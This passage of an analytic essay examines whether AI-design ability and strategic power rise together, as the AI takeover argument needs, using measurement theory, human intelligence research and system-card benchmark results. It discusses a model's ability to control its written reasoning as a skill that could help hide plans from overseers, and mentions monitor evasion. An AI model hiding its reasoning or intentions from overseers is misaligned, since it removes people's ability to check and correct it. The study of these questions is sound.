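The product is negative only when X wins on one ability and loses on the other. In *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023) prove the general result for any finite number of quantities, also by using their sum. They call it a folk result whose proof is hard to find. Among other things, they study when the loads on different roads rise and fall together. The idea is also standard in finance. In *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)*, Imamura and Kato (2025) apply it to losses. Comonotonic losses get worse together, so by a common measure of risk, an investor gains no protection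 by spreading money across them.

A small example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose three systems have *D* and *P* scores of 2 and 1, 5 and 4, and 9 and 7. Their totals are 3, 9 and 16, and a higher total always means more of both abilities. Now add a specialist with a *D* of 7 and a *P* of 2. Its total is 9, the same as the middle system's, even though it is better at designing AI and has less power. No other formula would work either, because it would have to score the specialist higher to reflect its design ability and the middle system higher to reflect its power.

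One number can hold enough information to record both abilities. If *D* and *P* are whole numbers below 100, we can write each with two digits and put *P* after *D*, so that a *D* of 37 and a *P* of 52 become 3,752. Anyone could recover both abilities from this score. But a system with a *D* of 38 and a *P* of 1 would score 3,801, and so would count as more intelligent than the first despite having almost no strategic power. The order of the scores matters because both premises are about what happens when intelligence is *high*.

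### When the order is only roughly the same

The condition fails if even one pair of systems ranks in opposite orders on the two abilities, and a strong correlation doesn't prevent this. If two abilities follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9, about one pair in seven will still rank in opposite orders.

Even two measures of general capability can disagree this much. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, ranks 74 models by a single ability score. The ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI). On the same bell-curve assumption, the two rankings would disagree about which model is more capable in roughly one pair in six.

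Developers could also break the condition on purpose by taking the system that is best at designing AI and training a copy to be very bad at negotiation, deception and planning against opponents. If the copy kept most of its design ability, it would beat nearly every other system at AI design but have less strategic power than many of them. The condition therefore almost certainly fails for the full set of possible systems. It might still hold among the systems that people build, but tests on today's systems could not guarantee that, since one new specialist would be enough to break it.

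The AI risk argument can hold despite many such exceptions. Suppose every system's *P* is at least half its *D*. One system might have a *D* of 100 and a *P* of 90, and another a *D* of 110 and a *P* of 60, which breaks the same-order condition. But if taking control requires a *P* of 500, every system with a *D* of 1,000 could still do it. Chalmers calls this kind of link loose tracking, and it doesn't require a score that represents both abilities.

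The same-order condition can also hold without helping the defender. If every system had the same strategic power, no system could be worse than another in that respect, and *D* alone could serve as the score. Yet the danger premise would be false if that shared level of power were too low to take control. So showing whether a single measure exists would not settle whether the argument succeeds. The danger premise depends on how much strategic power the best AI designers have.

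### What a definition can settle

A formula removes ambiguity, but it can't change how *D* and *P* vary across systems, so Fodor's dilemma recurs whenever a defender makes one premise easy to support. The table compares four illustrative definitions, none of them proposed in the literature.

| Definition of intelligence | Nearly true by definition | Needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *D* alone | A more intelligent AI is a better AI designer | A good enough AI designer could take control |
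| *P* alone | A sufficiently intelligent AI could take control | A powerful AI would produce rapidly more powerful successors |
| A weighted average of *D* and *P* | Neither premise | A high average comes with high values of both |
| The lesser of *D* and *P* | A sufficiently intelligent AI could take control, and is also a good AI designer | Designers would raise *P* as well as *D* in their successors |

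Defining intelligence as *D* doesn't make the whole growth premise true, because Thorstad's concern that gains may shrink would be just as serious under this definition.

The weighted average guarantees less than any of the others. A score near the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure, which is also a weighted sum, at least guarantees both abilities. But if the abilities have no maximum, no average guarantees both, since an AI with no strategic power could reach any score through AI design alone. Averages can also hide narrow strengths. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, quotes Epoch's own warning that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". An AI that was superb at designing AI but poor at most other things might score low for this reason.

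The most promising single measure is the lesser of the two abilities. A high score guarantees that both abilities are high, as with the lowest of Yudkowsky's figures in bits, so the danger premise is as secure as it is when intelligence means *P*.

This measure makes the growth premise harder to support. Suppose an AI has a *D* of 50 and a *P* of 20, and therefore an intelligence of 20. It builds a successor with a *D* of 100 and the same *P*, which builds another with a *D* of 200. AI-design ability has quadrupled, but intelligence is still 20. Intelligence grows only if the successors also gain strategic power, either because better AI happens to be better at strategy or because somebody wants it to be. The defender therefore needs the same evidence of a link between the two abilities as before, but now for the growth premise instead of the danger premise.

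If the same-order condition held, the choice among these definitions would matter much less. A system ahead on one ability would never be behind on the other, so no two definitions would rank a pair of systems in opposite orders. When the condition fails, the definitions can rank systems differently, and anyone who picks one has to justify what it leaves out. Chalmers sees this as a general problem for any measure of intelligence. He expects intelligence to correlate well with some capacities, perhaps calculation, and less well with others, perhaps wisdom, depending on how we measure it. He calls the strength of these correlations a substantive open question, though he suspects that enough capacities would increase together to make an intelligence explosion interesting.

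The average and the lesser also require a common unit. We can't say that a room is longer than it is warm, because length and temperature don't share one. If we measured AI design in units ten times as large, the AI with a *D* of 50 and a *P* of 20 would have a *D* of 5. Its intelligence, taken as the lesser score, would then depend on its design ability instead of its strategic power, even though the AI had not changed.

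### Claims that survive a change of scale

The problem of units affects single measures too. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how far we can alter the numbers without losing information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. Three of his types matter here:

| Type of scale | Example | Changes that lose no information | A claim about intelligence that it can support |
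|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Any change that keeps the order | This AI is above the level needed to take control |
| Interval | Celsius | A new unit and a new zero point | Each generation gains as much as the one before |
| Ratio | Kelvin | A new unit only | Each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent |

Sixty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as thirty. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and in kelvin they are about 333 and 303, so the ratio changes with the scale. Ratios describe the temperatures themselves only on a scale like kelvin, whose zero means no temperature. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens's rule was to use only statistics that stay the same when we switch between equally legitimate scales. *A theory of appropriate statistics*, a paper in the journal *Psychometrika*, turns this rule into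 a test for statements, whose truth or falsity should stay the same under every permissible change of scale.

The danger premise passes this test even on an ordinal scale. If we replace every score with its logarithm, the level needed to take control gets a new number, but the same systems are above it. Proportionate growth fails the test. Suppose four generations of AI score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1, so that each is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. On this scale, intelligence rises by the same amount each time, so the percentage gains shrink.

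Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. His proof requires strict tracking, meaning that the score of a designer's best product must rise in proportion to the designer's own score. Suppose a designer that scores 100 can build a system that scores 110, and a designer that scores 1,000 can build one that scores 1,100. Both scores are ten times as high for the better designer, so strict tracking holds. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the designers score 2 and 3, and their products about 2.041 and 3.041. The better designer's score is now 50 per cent higher, but its product's score is only 49 per cent higher, so strict tracking fails. Chalmers's proof no longer applies, even though the machines are the same, each can still build a better one, and the proof's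 conclusion that the scores pass every level remains true.

Anyone who is free to choose the scale can also do the reverse and turn steady progress into an explosion. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 show steady progress, but if we raise ten to the power of each score, we get 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones for the conclusion to be interesting. This excludes perverse scales, but our intuitions may be too imprecise to select a single measure. We are confident that people are more intelligent than mice, and we may have a rough sense of the distance between them. Chalmers relies on that sense when he describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Few people have any idea whether the human is ten or ten thousand times as intelligent as the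 mouse. Yet the hypothesis Thorstad criticises, that AI will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average human, is a claim about ratios.

If the choice of scale undermines the claim that intelligence will explode, it also undermines the sceptics' claim that it will level off gradually. According to a post on the blog of Princeton CITP (2018), a centre for technology policy, it is plausible that machine design will show the diminishing returns seen in chess, and the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. But returns that diminish on one scale can grow on another. For example, a steady rise in a player's chess rating is an exponential rise in their odds of winning.

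### The scales of existing AI measures

The scores that researchers now give AI models don't solve this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that one number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but it places models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's result depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. We could therefore add 100 to every capability and every difficulty without changing any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 50 to 55 points is a gain of 10 per cent, but after the shift the same rise is from 150 to 155, or about 3 per cent.

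*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scores of this kind as interval scales, so we can compare the gaps between models' scores but not the ratios. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number per model to compare the prices of AI services. It also has to set its scale by convention and then carry that scale from older benchmarks to newer ones.

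In the statistical model in *Messier*, each extra point of ability multiplies a system's odds of completing any given task by about 2.7. If ability rises by one point a year, progress is linear in points and exponential in odds. Both descriptions fit the same test results, so we can't use those results to determine which one shows how fast intelligence "really" grows.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) checks whether a test for language models might provide a ratio scale. The test uses a reference model to help measure the difficulty of each item. If the scale has a true zero, changing the reference model should change only the unit, as when we convert kelvin to rankine, which also starts at absolute zero. The paper correlates the abilities of twelve models as measured with different reference models, and presents this as an empirical check on a possibility, outside its main research questions.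 High correlations would be encouraging but couldn't show that the scale is a ratio scale, since Celsius and Fahrenheit readings correlate perfectly and neither is a ratio scale.

A defender would do better to describe growth without intelligence scores. For example, they could claim that an AI able to take control will exist within two years of the first AI that matches the best human AI designers. This claim refers only to two thresholds and the time between them, so whether it is true doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. To argue that gains compound, the defender could then use quantities with a natural zero, such as the number of human researchers whose work a system can do. Doubling that number means the same thing whether or not we also call it a doubling of intelligence.

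### Growth with two abilities

Growth doesn't require a single measure of intelligence at all. Suppose that strategic power helps an AI to get computers, money and data, which speed up its work on AI design. Suppose also that better AI design produces systems with more strategic power. The simplest equations for this are

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = aP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = bD$$

where *a* is how much each unit of strategic power adds to AI-design ability per month, and *b* is how much each unit of AI-design ability adds to strategic power. These equations and the numbers below are illustrations, and nobody has fitted them to real systems.

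Neither ability feeds directly on itself, but a combination of the two does:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\sqrt{b}\,D+\sqrt{a}\,P\right) = \sqrt{b}\,aP+\sqrt{a}\,bD = \sqrt{ab}\left(\sqrt{b}\,D+\sqrt{a}\,P\right)$$

The combination therefore grows exponentially at the rate √(*ab*). If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the rate is 0.2 a month, and the combination doubles about every three and a half months. This is a simple case of what Chalmers has in mind when he allows two abilities to amplify each other. Starting from a *D* of 10 and a *P* of 1, the abilities grow as follows:

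| Month | *D* | *P* | *D* divided by *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 17.8 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 44.9 | 21.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 328 | 164 | 2.0 |

The system starts out lopsided, but because its abilities raise each other, they soon settle into a ratio of two to one. From then on, its *D* gives a good idea of its *P*, and a single number becomes informative. At the start, the combined number is much less informative, because a system with a *D* of 2 and a *P* of 5 would have exactly the same value as this one, although its strengths are the reverse.

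The growth rate also doesn't require common units, so we don't have to decide how much AI-design ability is worth one unit of strategic power. If we measured strategic power in units half as large, every value of *P* would double. Each unit would then add only half as much to *D*, so *a* would fall to 0.2, while *b* would rise to 0.2. The rate √(*ab*) would still be 0.2.

If *b* is zero, strategic power doesn't grow. In the example, *P* stays at 1 and *D* rises by only 0.4 a month, reaching 18 after 20 months, so neither ability explodes.

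Suppose AI-design ability can amplify itself, so that *D* grows at 20 per cent a month (compounded continuously) whatever happens to *P*. After 20 months, *D* has risen from 10 to about 546. If *b* is zero, *P* is still 1. The growth premise is then true for AI-design ability, but the system is no closer to taking control than it was at the start.

A small positive *b* changes this. If *b* is 0.001, *P* is still under 4 after 20 months but reaches about 150 after 40. A weak link between the abilities would delay the danger but not prevent it, as long as *D* kept growing and the link stayed as strong. To estimate *b*, researchers would have to find out whether AI systems get better at strategy as they get better at designing AI.

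## Whether AI-design ability and strategic abilities rise together

In people, intelligence correlates weakly with influence over others. AI models' scores on different tests correlate more strongly. But developers work on many skills at once, so those scores could rise together even if getting better at AI design didn't improve a model's grasp of strategy.

### Intelligence and influence in people

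People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist John Carroll found this pattern in a review of 460 data sets, according to *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015). Charles Spearman, who first studied it in 1904, attributed it to general intelligence, or *g*, a kind of mental energy that people use in every intellectual task. Other researchers think the cause is environmental, since a child from a safe, healthy and stimulating home is better prepared for tests of every kind.

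Something like *g* in AI systems would be very useful to a defender of the risk argument, because an AI that increased its *g* to design better AI would also become a better strategist. But the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that correlations between tests are no evidence that *g* exists. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), he explains that factor analysis, the statistical method behind *g*, always finds a general factor when every correlation is positive. He generated random positive correlations for five imaginary tests a thousand times, and on average a single factor described 47 per cent of the variation in scores. For real intelligence tests, he puts the usual figure at around a third.

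Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914 that many separate abilities can produce the same pattern of positive correlations. Suppose the mind has 500 independent abilities of equal importance, and each test uses 250 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will then share about 125 abilities, half of the number each uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes a more general point in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007): even when all tests correlate positively, any number of dimensions may be needed to explain the results.

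A defender can accept all this, because the bridging premise requires only that AI-design ability and strategic power go together, whatever the reason. But the reason matters for predicting what happens next. If *g* were a single thing, anything that raised it would help with both. If Thomson's picture is right, training in AI design helps with strategy only as far as the two use the same abilities, so an AI could become far better at design by improving abilities that strategy doesn't use.

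Mental tests also measure neither AI design nor strategic power. Strenze collects meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of earlier studies, on how intelligence correlates with various kinds of success. Some of these are closer to what the argument needs:

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Education completed | 0.56 |
| Level of occupation | 0.43 |
| Productivity of the group a person leads | 0.33 |
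| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.20 |
| Research output in graduate school | 0.19 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 |

The leadership figures come from *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), which combined 151 samples and found an overall correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for samples that covered only a narrow range of intelligence. The paper concluded that the link is considerably weaker than earlier researchers had thought. If intelligence and leadership both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that the less intelligent person is the better leader in about 41 of every 100 pairs of people, compared with 50 if there were no connection. The link was stronger in studies that relied on how intelligent people seemed than in studies that used written tests, so some of it may reflect reputation.

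The figure for income comes from Strenze's own meta-analysis (2007), which covered nearly 59,000 people. Intelligence predicted a person's income about as well as their parents' income did. Wealth may matter more for power than income does, but the evidence linking it to intelligence is weaker still. *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used data on a large group of American baby boomers. It found that each extra IQ point went with between $234 and $616 more income a year, with other factors held constant, but found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth.

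These studies don't measure the correlation between skill at research and skill at gaining power, which would be closer to the bridging premise, and we can't work it out from the table. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.19 with research output and 0.25 with becoming a leader, the correlation between research output and becoming a leader could be anywhere from about −0.9 to nearly 1.

A defender could reply that people differ from one another in intelligence much less than they differ from chimpanzees. Correlations usually look weaker in a narrow range, which is why the correction raised the figure for leadership. Across a much wider range, the link between intelligence and power might be much stronger. This is a fair point, but we can't learn from studies of people how much stronger it would be.

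Some of the link between people's test scores and their success may also come from how institutions treat high scorers. Strenze describes one explanation in which universities and employers use tests to decide who gets good positions, so the score itself brings success. AI models could gain influence in the same way if companies gave the most responsibility to the models with the best scores. But the link would then depend on people's decisions, and it wouldn't help an AI that people had given no responsibility.

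### One factor from many benchmarks

Researchers now apply the same statistical methods to AI. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and convert every column to a common scale so that an easy test counts no more than a hard one. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first.

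Suppose there are *k* benchmarks, and every pair has the same positive correlation, *r*. The share of the total variation that the first component captures is then

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If every pair of five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance. If the correlations are 0.9, it accounts for 92 per cent. A large first component therefore mostly indicates that the correlations are high, without explaining why.

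AI models' scores on different benchmarks are very highly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that one component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Using a related method, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac (2024), reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, but they also needed a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

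These percentages depend on which benchmarks and models the researchers chose. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* presents its result partly as a criticism of current testing, because the result suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Other benchmarks can give very different results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. With a correlation that low, learning which of two models programs better gives us almost no help in predicting which one knows more.

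*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) analyses a larger and more varied set of tests, the 39 benchmarks behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, to find what a single number leaves out. The first component captures about half the variation in scores, and its weights on the benchmarks are all positive and fairly similar.

Two of these benchmarks have some bearing on the two premises. WeirdML asks models to solve unusual machine learning problems, and Balrog has them play games. Their weights in the first component are 0.26 and 0.27, so models that do well overall tend to do well on both. This mildly supports the bridging premise. But solving a small machine learning problem is very different from designing a new AI system, and the games are a poor test of competing with people.

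The second component is barely larger than we would expect from random data. It gives positive weights to tests of long tasks, such as office work in a simulated company, operating a computer or building factories in the game Factorio. It gives negative weights to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics problems. A colleague to whom the analyst showed these weights said, "it's Claude", meaning Anthropic's models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

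This pattern fits the companies' aims. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software with little supervision. It had made no similar effort in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional there. The evidence is weak, because the component is barely significant and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models. But it suggests that a developer can improve one group of abilities more than another.

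### Two explanations for the general factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities.

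AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better than specialized programs at many language tasks.

The difference matters for the AI risk argument because in the deep world, an AI that made itself better at AI design would become a better strategist even if nobody intended it. In the contingent world, its strategic ability would rise only if someone worked on that too. Today's companies have commercial reasons to improve many skills at once, but an AI directing its own development might have other priorities. It could work only on getting better at AI design, and the correlations among today's models would then disappear during the self-improvement that the growth premise describes.

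Epoch's analyst leans slightly more towards the contingent view because of the Claude pattern. The analyst thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence for that view, but notes that skills learned from such data might still transfer to other tasks. An uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill could help settle the question, since scores on it should correlate with the general component if the deep view is right. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for those models.

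Differences in release date make the correlations even harder to interpret, because newer models usually have more computing power and better training, and so tend to beat older ones at almost everything. On another page, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures. For example, one of its measures includes results for models released from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank the newest of these above the oldest.

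An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Two developers each release one model a year, and one of them always puts more effort into AI design than the other does:

| Year | Developer | AI-design ability | Strategic ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | Y | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | X | 32 | 28 |
| 2 | Y | 28 | 32 |
| 3 | X | 52 | 48 |
| 3 | Y | 48 | 52 |

Across all six models, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.97. Yet each year the better designer is the worse strategist.

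The table still gives the defender some support, because each model is better at both than all earlier ones. If this continued, strategic ability would eventually pass any level we named, including the one needed to take control. But the table doesn't show that better AI design *causes* better strategy. Both could rise because developers spend more each year, in which case faster gains in AI-design ability wouldn't necessarily speed up gains in strategic ability.

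### Tests of AI research and hacking

Tests that come closer to the two abilities appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable widely released model. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, so the figures are largely self-reported. It uses five tests of whether a model could help to build better AI:

- Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days.
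- Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- Speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip.
- Improve an existing model at a given task, with one chip and five hours.
- Solve 72 machine learning problems of the kind set in public competitions.

The score on the third test is the share of the original training time that the model saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, so it trains the small model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting version.

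Astra scored 78 per cent on the research bugs, clearly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also did better at speeding up training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before its release, found a similar gain when it asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers. A version of Astra trained to refuse fewer requests reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

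These tasks are real parts of AI research, but OpenAI cautions that success on its small training test doesn't show that a model could design and run a leading model's training. Choosing a promising research direction also takes skills that none of the five tests measures directly.

The strategic ability that the system card covers in most detail is hacking, one of Bostrom's six superpowers. Irregular, a security company, gave both models 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

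Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol at both AI research and hacking, as we would expect if the bridging premise is true. We can't tell from the scores which ability rose more, because the two kinds of test have no common unit.

Hacking is also the easiest case for the bridging premise, because it is probably the superpower that most resembles AI research. In both, a model reads unfamiliar code, guesses what is wrong, runs an experiment and tries again, often for hours. In Thomson's terms, the two use many of the same abilities. Persuasion and negotiation use fewer of those abilities, so a strong link between AI research and hacking doesn't imply an equally strong link between AI research and the social skills an AI might need to take control.

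One measurement in the system card is a little closer to a contest with people. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and human overseers can read it to check for harmful plans. OpenAI tests how well a model can control this reasoning by, for example, telling it to think about something other than the question. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that Astra was much better at this, but didn't test whether it could escape detection. The skill is relevant to strategy because it could help an AI hide its intentions, but following an instruction about what to think is much easier than deceiving a suspicious overseer.

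### Models that rank in opposite orders

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is a weak test of the same-order condition, because Astra is ahead on most things. It would be better to look for a reversed pair among models of similar overall ability. The appendix to OpenAI's system card covers a third model, GPT-6 Sol, which scores slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the research bugs and lower at writing fast hardware code. If GPT-6 Sol were the better strategist, the two would be a reversed pair.

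The table gives the three models' results on tests related to strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench figure and Astra's ExploitGym figure come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online article that reproduces OpenAI's results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in large programs) | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym (making use of known flaws) | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
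| Sandbox Bench (flaws in software like OpenAI's own) | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| ExploitBench (known flaws in one browser component) | 78.5% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Control over written reasoning | 16.1% | 23.2% | 60.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro and ExploitGym, just as it does at AI research. GPT-6 Sol scores slightly higher on ExploitBench, but the evidence is poor. OpenAI suspects that the training data for both GPT-6 models included some of the software flaws used in the benchmark. It has also changed its scoring method slightly over time, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI judges GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol about equal at hacking overall.

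Control over written reasoning is a better candidate. GPT-6 Sol leads by seven percentage points, and it leads on all three of OpenAI's sets of questions, though not for every kind of instruction. So a model that is somewhat worse at two tests of AI research seems to be better at a skill that could help it hide its plans. But in a separate test, OpenAI saw no tendency or ability in GPT-6 Sol to evade a monitor it knew about, so being able to control its reasoning on request may not have made it any better at deception.

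The difference in AI research could also be partly luck. With only 41 bugs, each one counts for about 2.4 percentage points, so a slightly lower score may mean that GPT-6 Sol fixed one or two fewer bugs. The lower score for hardware code makes a real difference more likely, but both tests cover only part of AI design, and GPT-6 Sol could be equally good at the rest.

Which model ranks higher can also depend on how much thinking we allow. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol has the higher success rate when both models write about the same amount and the budget is small, but GPT-5.6 Sol reaches a higher maximum when the budget is large. To compare hacking with AI research, we would therefore have to give the models the same budget for both kinds of task, and there may be no single correct budget.

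Bostrom counts technology research among the superpowers, so performance in biology is also relevant. OpenAI asked the three models to predict the results of four kinds of biological experiment. Astra is clearly better at AI research than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had the best score on only one of these tests. GPT-6 Sol was best on two, and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. For example, in predicting which mutations would appear in viruses that infect bacteria, GPT-5.6 Sol had an error score of 11.35, while Astra had 12.58 (lower is better).

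Some of these differences are tiny, and predicting mutations in a laboratory dish is not a strategic ability. But the results count against a simple version of the deep world, where progress in AI research and hacking would bring progress in everything else. SecureBio's results were also mixed. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on one set of virology questions, but it scored 61.6 per cent on another biology test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6 per cent.

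Test scores can also reflect a model's refusals as well as its ability. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about biology. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent when refusals counted as failures and 90 per cent when they counted as successes. A gap this large could easily put two models in the wrong order of ability. Such training could also make an AI appear to lack a strategic ability that it has learned not to show.

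None of these comparisons proves that the same-order condition fails for overall AI-design ability and strategic power, but together they make it doubtful that the condition holds exactly, even among models from one company. This counts against using a single score to represent both abilities, but a few reversals among similar models do little to weaken the bridging premise.

### Different danger levels for different abilities

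OpenAI also rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. According to an OpenAI announcement before the release, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

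Astra's ratings are compatible with strategic ability and AI-design ability rising together, because the levels OpenAI set for them may differ in difficulty. Suppose the two abilities always had the same value, and OpenAI had set the Critical level for hacking at 60 and the High level for self-improvement at 80. A model with a value of 70 would reach the first level and miss the second. The ratings show that OpenAI assesses the abilities separately, but not how the abilities are related.

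The same-order condition would fail if one model were rated higher for self-improvement and another were rated higher for cybersecurity. OpenAI's ratings contain no such pair. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Astra are all rated below High in self-improvement, and Astra is rated above the other two in cybersecurity. But the ratings have so few levels that two models could differ a good deal and still get the same rating.

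Astra's ratings cast doubt on the usual order of events in the AI risk argument. In Bostrom's story, a system first becomes excellent at improving AI and then gives itself the other superpowers. Astra reached OpenAI's highest level of concern about hacking while people were directing its development, before it reached even the High level for self-improvement. If other strategic abilities followed the same path, AI could become dangerous without an intelligence explosion. This would make the danger premise more plausible, but that premise would no longer rest on the growth premise.

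### A more direct test

All this evidence comes from comparing models that differ in many ways, including their size, their training data and what their developers wanted from them. To separate these influences, researchers could take two copies of the same model and give one extra training in AI research and the other an equal amount in something unrelated. They would then test both on persuasion, negotiation and hacking tasks that neither had seen.

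If the first copy improved more at these tasks, getting better at AI design would bring at least some strategic ability, and the size of the difference would help to estimate *b*, the link between the two abilities. If both copies improved equally, the correlation between benchmarks would have to come from something else, such as general experience with long tasks. The experiment would be worth repeating with models of several sizes, because a link absent in small models might appear in larger ones.

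A variation would match the growth premise even more closely. Researchers could ask a model to build a better AI researcher, without mentioning strategy, and then test the strategic abilities of what it built. If each generation were better at strategy than the last, the same process would provide evidence for both the growth and danger premises. But the defender of the argument would have to explain where strategic skills would come from if the successors became much better at research and no better at, for example, negotiation.

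Either experiment would still need good tests of strategy. Hacking challenges leave out much of strategy because a flaw in a program doesn't change while the model looks for it, whereas a rival negotiator or a security team would notice what the model was doing, change their plans and call for help.

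## Whether strategic power can be measured as an ability

An AI agent that breaks into a company's network today may fail tomorrow if the company changes its passwords, even though the agent is just as skilled. Its strategic power has fallen, because power depends partly on access, resources, allies and opponents. But the proof about the same-order condition treated strategic power as a number, *P*, that is a property of the system, like its AI-design ability, *D*. If two copies of one model can differ in power because only one has money and chips, no score for the model alone can determine *P*, even if skill at AI design and skill at strategy always rise together.

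### The case for separating intelligence from power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that someone asked him what intelligence is. He said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is almost Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had defined intelligence as power. He thinks Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Technical brilliance brings far less power. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

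This objection applies less to Legg and Hutter's formula than to Patel's one-line definition. The formula scores every agent across the same environments, so Trump would get no credit for already being president. His score would reflect how well he would do as a president, a prisoner, a subsistence farmer and so on. But his rivals need to know what he can do from the White House, which that score doesn't measure.

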